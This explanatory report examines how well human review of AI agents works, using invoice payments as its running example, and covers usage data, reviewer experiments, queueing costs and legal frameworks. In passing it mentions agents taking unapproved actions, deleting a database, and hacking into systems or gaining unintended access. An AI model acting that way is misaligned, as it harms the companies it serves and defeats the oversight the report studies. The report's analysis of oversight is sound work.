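Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code both approve actions automatically and interrupt the agent more often than new users. Full automatic approval rises from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rise from 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops) among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

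Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, experienced users no longer attend to harmless steps and focus on the moments that matter.

That reading calls for caution. Some of the increase is almost automatic, since a user who has switched off approval requests can no longer object by declining one. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

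Other figures look more like neglect. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of requests in an earlier post and 97% in August. The two figures may not cover the same users, but neither suggests much scrutiny.

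The data don't show whether users catch agents' errors, because Anthropic counted interruptions and not the errors that users missed. The number of interruptions doesn't measure how well someone supervises, since a user can interrupt twice and miss nothing, or interrupt ten times and still miss the agent deleting a database. A fair test would plant the same errors in sessions with and without automatic approval and compare how many errors users stopped in time.

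Even if experienced users are directing their attention well, relying on interruptions may not suit payments. Programmers can usually undo an agent's mistake, and in a sample of actions from customers' agents, Anthropic's model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. Half of all turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds. A controller who relied on interrupting an invoice agent working at this speed would often be too late unless the payment system delayed each batch.

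### Remedies that researchers have tested

Showing reviewers the evidence beside the request has had disappointing results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first tested three ways of summarising an agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

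The researchers then built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the ordinary one. People who found an error took about 230 seconds with the new interface, instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. The gain came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. When people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

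One possible cause is that the checklist showed a green tick whenever the agent claimed to have met a requirement, even if the claim was wrong. An invoice reviewer should therefore see the delivery record itself instead of a tick marking the delivery as matched.

Reviewers also need evidence that suits the kind of error. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people reviewed finished agent runs either in a chat or as a diagram of the workflow. The diagram helped more clearly when the mistake was visible in the workflow's structure, and was less useful when the agent had accepted a fictional place as a real European location. If an agent processed an invoice, for example, a diagram might show that it skipped the delivery check, but not that somebody had forged the delivery note.

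Planting errors is the best-supported way to measure how well reviewers catch them, since the experiments use the same method. A finance department could add faulty invoices to normal batches and block their payment in the payment system. If reviewers caught 30 out of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. For an agent that errs in 2% of cases, about 0.6% to 1.1% of cases would still contain an error after review.

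The company should spread the planted invoices over several months. Adding 50 to a month with 60 real errors would nearly double the error rate, and reviewers who find more mistakes may become more alert. The planted errors should also resemble the ones the company fears, because reviewers who catch a wrong total may still miss a changed bank account.

Planted errors may also make reviewers better, but this is less certain. After the first round of Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw how their solutions had done. Their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51% in the second round, but they had also had more practice. A visible failure may help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so this is weak evidence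 of how long vigilance lasts. If the effect is that brief, planting an error once a quarter would do almost nothing for attention.

Only indirect evidence supports sending reviewers fewer, better-chosen requests. Anthropic's testers did worse after many requests, and its users reject plans far more often than single commands, but neither result comes from a trial that gave one group fewer requests and counted the errors that got through. The benefit depends on how well the requests are chosen. Suppose reviewers see all 3,000 invoices and catch 20% of the 60 errors. An escalation rule then sends them only 240 invoices, which contain 40 of the errors. If they now catch 60% of the errors they see, they catch 24 instead of 12, and the residual error falls from 1.6% to 1.2%. If they still catch 20%, they catch only eight, and the residual error rises to 1.7%.

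An agent can choose some of the points at which a human should step in. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, so a company deploying it still needs its own escalation rules.

### Remedies that are still only recommendations

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate friction at important points. For an invoice, the controller might have to type in the amount from the original document before seeing the agent's figure. This would reduce the agent's influence on the controller's judgement, but it would take longer, and if every invoice required it, typing the amount could become as automatic as clicking to approve.

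The decline that Anthropic measured after 50 requests is some reason to try rotating reviewers, but Anthropic did not test whether a fresh reviewer would do better. One drawback of rotation is that a colleague on a two-hour shift will not know a supplier as well as the controller who has handled it for years.

Reviewers also need to keep their skills. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* quotes the analyst Fern Halper, who worries that junior staff no longer learn the processes they will have to supervise, because agents do the work they used to learn from. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment makes this plausible. A company could have its clerks process some invoices by hand each month, which would also give it independent answers to compare with the agent's.

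The same article argues for letting reviewers refuse without penalty. In it, Dan Leiva, who advises executives on AI, argues that nobody will press the red button if they suffer for it. This is an experienced adviser's opinion rather than a test result, but it is easy to act on. Managers could stop counting held invoices against the reviewers who held them and charge late fees to a central budget. They would still need to watch for unfounded rejections, since a reviewer who held everything would never miss an error. Planting errors would also help, because the company could then judge reviewers by what they catch rather than by how quickly they clear the queue.

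## How much speed human review costs

Companies lose time to human approval at two points. Before launch, legal, security and compliance staff have to approve the project, which usually happens once but can take months. After launch, reviewers have to approve the agent's actions, which takes minutes but happens every day. The two delays need different remedies. For an invoice agent, a faster security review would shorten the wait before launch, while dropping sign-off on small payments would shorten the controller's queue afterward.

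### Reviewers and queues

Suppose, for illustration, that a larger company than the one in the earlier examples has an agent that prepares 1,200 invoices a day for payment, that each review takes 3 minutes, and that each reviewer works 360 minutes a day. Reviewing every invoice takes 3,600 minutes a day, or 10 people working full time. If clerks used to spend 10 minutes processing each invoice by hand, the company needed about 33 people for the job, so full review uses 30% of the time the agent saves.

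The number of reviewers has to grow with the agent's workload. At 2,400 invoices a day, the company would need 20 reviewers. If they reviewed only 39.2% of invoices, the rate GPT-5.4 needed in Scale AI's test, four people could handle the original 1,200.

These figures assume that invoices arrive at an even pace, so that no reviewer is ever idle or overloaded. A standard queueing model called M/M/1 drops that assumption. It has one reviewer, and both the arrivals and the review times vary at random. Let u be the share of the reviewer's time in use. On average, a new invoice finds u/(1 − u) others ahead of it, including the one on the reviewer's screen. Each takes 3 minutes, and then the new invoice needs its own 3 minutes, so the average time to clear a review is

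3 × u/(1 − u) + 3 = 3/(1 − u) minutes

| Reviewer's time in use | Invoices a day | Average time to clear a review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 96 | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 108 | 30 minutes |
| 95% | 114 | 60 minutes |

Going from 96 invoices a day to 114 quadruples the time each one takes, including its wait in the queue. At 100% of the reviewer's capacity, the queue keeps getting longer. Leaving the reviewer idle for a fifth of the day keeps the queue short, though a manager may see that time as wasted.

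Real queues can be faster or slower than this. If every review took exactly 3 minutes, the average time per invoice for a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time would fall from 60 minutes to about 32. If most invoices arrived on the last day of the month, it would rise. If eleven reviewers each took the next invoice from a shared list, the 1,200 invoices would take about 5 minutes each on average, including waiting, even with the reviewers busy 91% of the time. With one equally busy reviewer working alone, each invoice would take about 33 minutes. But if two of the eleven were off sick, the other nine would fall 120 invoices further behind every day.

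An hour's wait rarely matters for a bill due in 30 days, so the main cost of reviewing invoices is reviewers' wages. Waiting matters more when an agent has to stop several times during one task. If setting up a new supplier needs six approvals in a row and each takes an hour to clear, the job takes most of a working day, though reviewers spend only 18 minutes of that time on it.

### When a review pays for itself

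A review is worth doing if

chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the review

Suppose the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, reviewers catch 70% of the errors, and each review takes 3 minutes at $60 an hour, which costs $3. Review then saves money only if catching an error avoids an average loss of more than $3 / (0.01 × 0.7), or about $430.

A catch rate of 70% is optimistic. The loss would have to exceed about $770 at the 39% that programmers achieved with silent defects, and about $2,200 at the 13.6% that Anthropic's paid testers achieved. False rejections also raise the threshold. If reviewers hold up 5% of correct invoices and each costs $10 to sort out, the threshold at a 70% catch rate rises from $430 to about $500.

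The threshold also rises as the agent improves. If its error rate falls to 0.1%, a review is worthwhile only if it would avoid a loss of more than about $4,300. A company that keeps reviewing everything then pays the same wages to prevent a tenth as many errors. But if invoices with new bank details are wrong 10% of the time, reviewing one is worthwhile if it would avoid a loss of more than $43. For the same potential loss, a 3-minute review is worth 100 times as much on these invoices as on those with a 0.1% error rate, which is a strong argument for escalating by risk.

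When the company pays an invoice by mistake, it usually loses less than the full amount. If it recovers 90% of what it mistakenly pays to regular suppliers, a wrong payment of $4,300 costs it $430.

The rule uses averages, so it is a poor guide to losses that the company could not survive. It also leaves out the value of what reviews reveal about the agent. A company that stopped checking invoices under the threshold would soon no longer know whether the error rate was still 1%, so it should keep checking a random sample even where a single review costs more than it is likely to save.

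### A software company that doubled its output

Software development provides better measurements of review than accounts payable, because coding systems record when each review happens. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the main version.

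The company approached the target after ten months. Developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. In the queueing model, a reviewer who is already busy more than half the day cannot take on twice the load without shortening or skipping some reviews.

At the company, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

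Careful review also got slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human reviewer's comment took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to completion. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered more fully, but only because more code was bypassing careful review.

Pull requests that carried the company's "created by AI" label took about 20% longer to merge after first human review than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The difference may not all be due to reviewing AI's work, because the labelled changes may have been more complicated in ways that size does not capture. The measured time also includes hours when nobody was looking at the code, so the 20% does not mean that reviewers did 20% more work.

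The study is good evidence that review capacity fell behind and that careful review slowed down as a result. It cannot show how much output the company would have lost by requiring human review of everything, because the company never tried this. The setting was also unusually favourable, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects.

Lighter review did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures don't capture outages or code that is hard to maintain, and He and colleagues say they cannot rule out harm to quality.

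### More code, but not as many more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved changes to code). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

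Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human work. In a simplified single-stage version that gives the two equal weight, output is

Y = [(x⁻³ + h⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)

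where x is the amount of code and h is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

The difference between 180% and 30% does not measure how much human review slowed developers. Demirer and colleagues did not time any reviewers; they inferred the bottleneck by fitting their model to the pattern of results. The human work after coding also includes combining changes and managing releases. A release can also contain more changes than it used to, in which case the number of releases understates what developers shipped.

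Faster review might not have produced much of value either. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in their total use during the first three months after launch. Perhaps people did not want the extra apps or could not find them. The study supports the general point that speeding up one stage of work moves the delay to another, but it does not estimate how much of that delay comes from review.

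### Waiting for project approval

Most of the evidence on project approval comes from surveys by companies that sell help with it. One sponsor is Avanade, a consultancy that specialises in Microsoft products and whose *Get started on AI readiness* offers to help clients define their AI governance. For Avanade's survey, the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Gadgets Magazine's *79 Percent of APAC Firms Say AI Spending Is Too Incremental* (2026) reports that they came from 11 markets and that 1,400 were in Asia-Pacific.

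*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 87% of respondents said AI initiatives need faster authorisation to stay competitive. Of those, 91% also said their company's approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI needs to be more effective, so about 79% of all respondents wanted both. The two goals are compatible because an approval process can be slow and still achieve little. For example, a committee might spend three weeks on an invoice agent's paperwork and never test whether the agent can pay a supplier without permission.

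The 87% measures opinion, and most managers would say they want to "stay competitive". It also probably relates more to launching projects than to approving each action. In the same survey, between 54% and 59% of respondents, depending on the type of AI, said their systems could already act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. Only 26% put deploying AI as quickly as possible among their highest priorities, compared with 45% for strong governance, access controls and responsible use.

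OneTrust, which sells AI governance software, has evidence more specific to agents. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* reports that, in OneTrust's 2026 survey, governance, risk or review requirements "slowed, paused, or complicated" agentic workflows more often than any other type of AI initiative. It also reports that 96% of respondents said this had happened to at least one of their AI initiatives, though the wording is broad enough to include having to fill in an extra form. The article gives no sample size. OneTrust surveyed 1,250 governance executives in North America and Europe for the previous year's edition, according to its *Organizations Are Spending Almost 40% More Time on AI Risk YoY* (2025).

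Respondents most often blamed these delays on data quality, access, privacy and security. They also cited manual or inconsistent reviews, but less often. If an invoice agent has to wait because nobody knows which staff can see suppliers' bank details, faster approval won't shorten the wait.

AvePoint (2026), another vendor of governance software, surveyed 750 leaders responsible for data or AI with Osterman Research. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 86% of the leaders' organisations had delayed agent deployments, by almost six months on average, mainly because of concerns about data security and governance. The organisations presumably spent some of that time on repairs that the agents needed anyway.

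A delay of this length can cost more than reviewing every action. In the illustrative company, the agent saves clerks 12,000 minutes of work a day, and full review takes 3,600 minutes. At $60 an hour, the net saving is $8,400 a day, so a six-month delay of about 125 working days costs $1.05 million. That would pay for more than a year of full review. If a board is holding up an agent because it doubts the agent's accuracy, it may do better to launch now with a person approving every payment. If the problem is a security hole, approval gates might not cover it.

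Project approval is often slow because staff repeat the same work. In ITWeb's *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink*, Warren Olivier of the data platform vendor Cloudera says that staff must approve the data sources, access to the results and a plan for handling errors for each new use of AI. Companies often do this by hand for each project, and sometimes again for each cloud service the project uses. A company could instead approve a supplier database and its access rules once and let later projects rely on that decision. Cloudera sells software that applies common rules across systems, so Olivier has a commercial interest in recommending this kind of approach.

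Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, based on a survey of 200 technical leaders and practitioners at companies with at least 1,000 employees, also attributes delays to centralised approval boards. If a board meets once a month, a proposal waits about two weeks on average to be discussed. Letting the compliance team approve low-risk projects between meetings would remove most of that wait, and MSD has taken a step in this direction with a lighter procedure for its simplest agents.

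*AI and governance issues*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports on a Grant Thornton survey that asked leaders what contributed to AI underperforming or failing at their companies. The most common answer, chosen by 46%, was "governance or compliance barriers". But leaders could have chosen it because approval took too long or because their company had approved something it shouldn't have.

### What weak review costs

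Skipping review can also take up staff time. If the agent gets 1% of 1,200 invoices wrong, it makes 12 errors a day. Suppose each wrong payment takes an hour of calls to the supplier and the bank to clear up, which would occupy two people. Reviewers who caught 70% of the errors would save about 1.4 of those jobs, but full review takes 10 people, so the time saved would not justify it. The money saved might justify it if each error costs $500, because full review would then prevent losses of $4,200 a day for $3,600 in wages.

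There is some evidence of extra rework in software. He and colleagues cite *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026), which found that agent-written code "churns" more than human-written code, meaning that developers rewrite or delete more of it. Mistakes that reviewers missed may not be the reason, since developers also rewrite code when their plans change.

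Incidents appear to be common, but the figures vary widely. AvePoint reports that 88.4% of organisations had at least one agent-related security incident in the past year. Optro's *As AI Agents Enter Enterprise Workflows, Accountability Becomes the New Competitive Advantage* (2026) reports agent-related incidents at nearly two-thirds of organisations. In OneTrust's survey, nearly half of respondents reported an incident in which AI systems or agents took unapproved actions. All three companies sell governance software, and each counted something different. None of the figures shows how many incidents a human reviewer would have prevented.

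Pogorelec reports that in Avanade's survey, 46% of companies that had deployed or scaled AI quickly had security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% had lost visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. Without the same figures for slower companies, we cannot tell whether speed made these problems more likely.

The most expensive result of weak review may be having to withdraw the agent. In the illustrative company, clerks would again have to process 1,200 invoices a day by hand, which would cost $12,000 a day. A month without the agent would cost about $252,000, the same as 70 working days of full review, and the company might no longer employ the 33 clerks needed to do the work.

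Wakefield Research surveyed 1,500 IT leaders and decision-makers for Cloudera in September 2026. ITWeb reports that 98% of their organisations had withdrawn an AI deployment because of hallucinations, errors or unexpected behaviour. Olivier points out that a company can only withdraw a deployment it is monitoring, so some of these withdrawals are a sign of good monitoring. The 98% covers all kinds of AI and would include a chatbot switched off after a day.

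Slow approval can lead to work that nobody reviews. In OneTrust's survey, 33% of respondents said employees had used unapproved AI tools because approved ones were not available quickly enough. A clerk tired of waiting for the official invoice agent might paste suppliers' bank details into a public chatbot, where the company has no approval gate, spending limit or log. A board that adds a month to project approval should take this risk into account.

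## Whether human oversight satisfies directors' duties and regulators

The main rules on oversight seldom require slow and expensive approvals, but a company may keep them because it believes the law does. Only one narrow provision in the table requires people to confirm individual results. The table compares Delaware company law, the EU AI Act, two documents from US bank regulators, Singapore's framework for agents and an accord that six AI companies signed at the White House.

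| Rule | Approval of individual actions | Ability to intervene | System of oversight | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware directors' duty of oversight | No | Not specified | Required, with reports to the board | Binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (developers of high-risk systems) | Only for remote biometric identification | Required | Developers must design for it | Binding, but postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (companies using those systems) | No | Overseers need the authority to act | Required, with monitoring and logs | Binding, but postponed |
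| US guidance on banks' models, April 2026 | No | Not specified | Recommended, but not for agents | Advice |
| US framework for bank examiners, November 2026 | An option for riskier uses | An option for riskier uses | Suggested | Advice |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Recommended for significant actions | Recommended | Recommended | Advice |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Not specified | Promised, with a board committee | Voluntary |

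### What Delaware expects of directors

Many large US companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors owe them. The duty of oversight comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, in which shareholders sued the directors of a healthcare company after illegal payments to doctors cost it about $250 million. The judge approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that brings them the information they need.

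Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to use it, for example by ignoring its warnings. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, not just carelessness. This is difficult, and most such claims fail. Directors still take the successful ones seriously, because a company can shield them from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith.

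*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned the alleged failure of Blue Bell Creameries' board to set up a system for monitoring food safety. Three people had died after eating the company's ice cream, which was contaminated with listeria. The company had food-safety manuals, government inspectors visited its plants, and managers received the test results. But according to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must pass on warnings. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and following the safety regulations did not prove the board was monitoring safety. The court did not decide whether the directors were liable, because the case had not reached trial.

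An approval gate can help directors show that they tried to oversee the agent. If management told the audit committee each quarter how many of the invoice agent's payments a person examined, how many they rejected and what went wrong, the minutes would record that the directors had a reporting system and asked questions about it.

The gate alone cannot show that the directors met their duty, because its approval records cover only what the reviewers did. Blue Bell's managers also had controls, but its directors allegedly knew little about listeria. Directors would be just as uninformed about payments if the gate's reports never left the finance department. If the reports do reach them and show that reviewers approve each batch in four seconds, the directors have been warned, and failing to respond could count against them.

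A board can also meet the duty without routine approvals. If it chooses spending limits and monitoring after a serious discussion, receives regular reports and acts on bad ones, it has made the good-faith effort that courts require, even if one fraudulent payment gets through. It also matters how central the agent's work is to the business, since paying suppliers is a back-office task at an ice cream company but moving money is central to a bank.

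No Delaware court appears to have ruled on how the duty applies to AI. The closest cases concern cybersecurity. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to break into customers' systems. The full board had allegedly gone about two years without a cybersecurity report. The judge thought this reporting was poor but did not see bad faith, and noted that the shareholders had not alleged that the company broke the law. By that reasoning, directors face less risk of liability from an agent that merely loses money than from one that breaks the law while they ignore the signs.

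Executives can be liable too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the same court held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. A finance director who knew that nobody was really checking the invoice agent's payments, and told no one, could therefore face a claim even if the board did not know.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's oversight rules apply only to systems that the law classes as high-risk. These include AI for listed uses, such as selecting job applicants, grading exams and judging creditworthiness. They also include AI that is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as a lift or toy, and AI that is itself such a product. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for products to 2 August 2028.

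An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to it. That could change if the company also used the agent for staff expenses. Checking receipts would probably stay outside the rules, but scoring employees' honesty might not, because the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. The compliance team should therefore check the list again whenever the agent gets a new business function.

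Article 14 is addressed to the developer, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
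- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

None of this requires a person to approve each result. A recruiter who watches an agent rank applicants, and who can change the ranking or switch the agent off, may satisfy the article just as well as one who approves every decision. But she must be able to intervene in practice. If the agent sends rejection letters within seconds, she can reverse a rejection only after the letter has gone out. A short delay before sending would give her time to step in.

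The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows some exemptions for police, border and asylum work. This rule shows that lawmakers knew how to require human approval before action, and they did so where a mistake could lead to an innocent person's arrest.

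Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. A deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities. Employers must inform workers before using such a system on them. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small companies.

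The law sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A deployer could train its reviewers and give them every power on the list, and they could still miss many errors, as reviewers did in several experiments. Regulators and courts have yet to decide whether such oversight counts as effective. A company that tests its reviewers with planted errors will at least have better evidence to show them than a training certificate.

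### What US bank regulators expect

US banks have long had guidance on "model risk", the danger of losing money by relying on a faulty or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the 2011 version in April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

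SR 26-2 does not provide a basis for requiring sign-off on an agent's actions, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

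Some of its ideas are useful for agents anyway. The Federal Reserve recommends "effective challenge", in which people with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes examine a model critically. They review the model and do not approve each output. If a bank wants to use a model for something new, the guidance recommends further analysis and a fresh look at the controls. If an urgent need means the bank has to start before it finishes validating the model, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. The case for widening an agent's authority in stages is similar.

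The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the regulators would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times and based on unnamed sources, says the three agencies were already questioning banks directly by October. They reportedly asked what limits banks put on agents, how banks monitor and approve agents' actions, whether they can audit agents' decisions, how they would shut an agent down and whether humans remain involved in key decisions.

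On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework that covers agents. It calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order that President Trump signed in September, but it is about ordinary banking tasks such as payments and fraud detection. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

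According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework lets a bank choose between having a person approve an agent's actions (human-in-the-loop) and having a person monitor them (human-on-the-loop). The choice depends on the consequences, the agent's autonomy, how easily the action can be reversed and how many cases there are. Monitoring counts as human-on-the-loop only if the person has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

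The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists payment agents, instant credit decisions and systems that release payments held for suspected fraud among the uses that may get closer attention. The OCC's framework has four illustrative risk levels but assigns no fixed controls to any of them, so it does not require a person to approve every payment, even at the highest level.

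Lawyers who have studied the OCC's framework agree that a reviewer's sign-off may not be enough. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) advises banks to consider whether reviewers have the information, authority and practical ability to find errors and intervene in time. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), relying on an analysis by the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that the OCC does not regard just clicking "approve" as real oversight.

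The OCC wrote the framework with the help of AI, and a footnote records that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Readers can't tell from the footnote how thorough that review was, just as a board can't tell from a column of approvals.

Approval records are still worth keeping. A bank that gives an agent a lower risk rating because a person checks its work may have to prove that the checking is real. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) notes that records of approvals and interventions can help show this, and that activity logs may be needed to assess whether the agent stayed within its authority.

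Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes a purpose statement in which a bank sets out, in testable terms, what an agent may do alone and what needs review, approval or escalation. The bank may treat any action outside that purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. For example, if an agent permitted only to prepare payments released one, the bank could record a failure even if the supplier and amount were correct. Steptoe adds that changing an agent's authority can alter its risk even if the model stays the same.

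The OCC's suggestions for directors are modest. Morrison Foerster reports that the board and senior management may set the level of risk they accept, name accountable executives and receive information on important uses. The framework does not call for the board to approve individual agents.

The framework is advice to examiners. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Crowell & Moring explains that departing from it does not by itself justify a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding of a problem the bank has to fix. Existing law still binds banks, whether or not a person approved the agent's action. If an agent gives customers false information about fees, the bank may have broken consumer protection law, and the reviewer's approval of the message would be a poor defence.

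### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's IMDA published a voluntary framework for agentic AI. IMDA asks companies to limit an agent's risks before they deploy it, make people meaningfully accountable for it, put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly. Companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do, whether or not they follow the framework.

Of the documents compared here, IMDA's comes closest to recommending human sign-off for ordinary companies, because of the approval points described earlier for payments and other irreversible actions. But IMDA also recognises that human oversight can become less effective over time. As well as setting approval points, it advises companies to train reviewers to recognise common failures and to check regularly that the oversight still works.

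The framework is voluntary, so breaching it carries no penalty in itself. A board can make parts of it binding inside the company by writing them into policy, and a customer can do the same through a contract.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable AI models. The companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work and the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls.

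The fourth layer concerns the board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's text, under which each company will designate "an independent committee of the board of directors". The committee will receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure the company deals with the problems they find. The accord does not require a person to approve what a model does.

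The accord is a promise with no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company could choose an evaluator and a standard that suit it. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

The accord could have a legal effect that its text does not mention. If the company is a Delaware corporation and an auditor warns the committee of a problem, shareholders could later ask what the committee did about it. Directors without such a committee might more easily claim that they never knew, but *Marchand* makes that defence risky when the danger is central to the business.

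A company that only uses an invoice agent has made no commitments under the accord, but its directors could copy the arrangement on a small scale. The finance department would run the controls, the compliance team would test them, an outside auditor would examine a sample, and all three would report to the audit committee. The committee could then learn about a failing control from someone other than the finance director who wants the agent to have more authority.

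### Complete records and a failed duty

Suppose a lender in the EU uses an agent to assess applications for personal loans in 2028, when Article 26 applies. The agent recommends accepting or refusing each applicant, and a person must confirm the recommendation before the lender sends its decision. The lender handles 400 applications a day, or about 100,000 a year. It can produce the reviewer's name, the time and the decision for each one.

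The lender has two reviewers, who each work 360 minutes a day. They have 1.8 minutes per application, which is not enough to open an applicant's bank statements. Both came from customer service and have had no training in credit. They reverse 12 recommendations over the year, and each reversal needs the consent of a manager who has a target for decisions per day.

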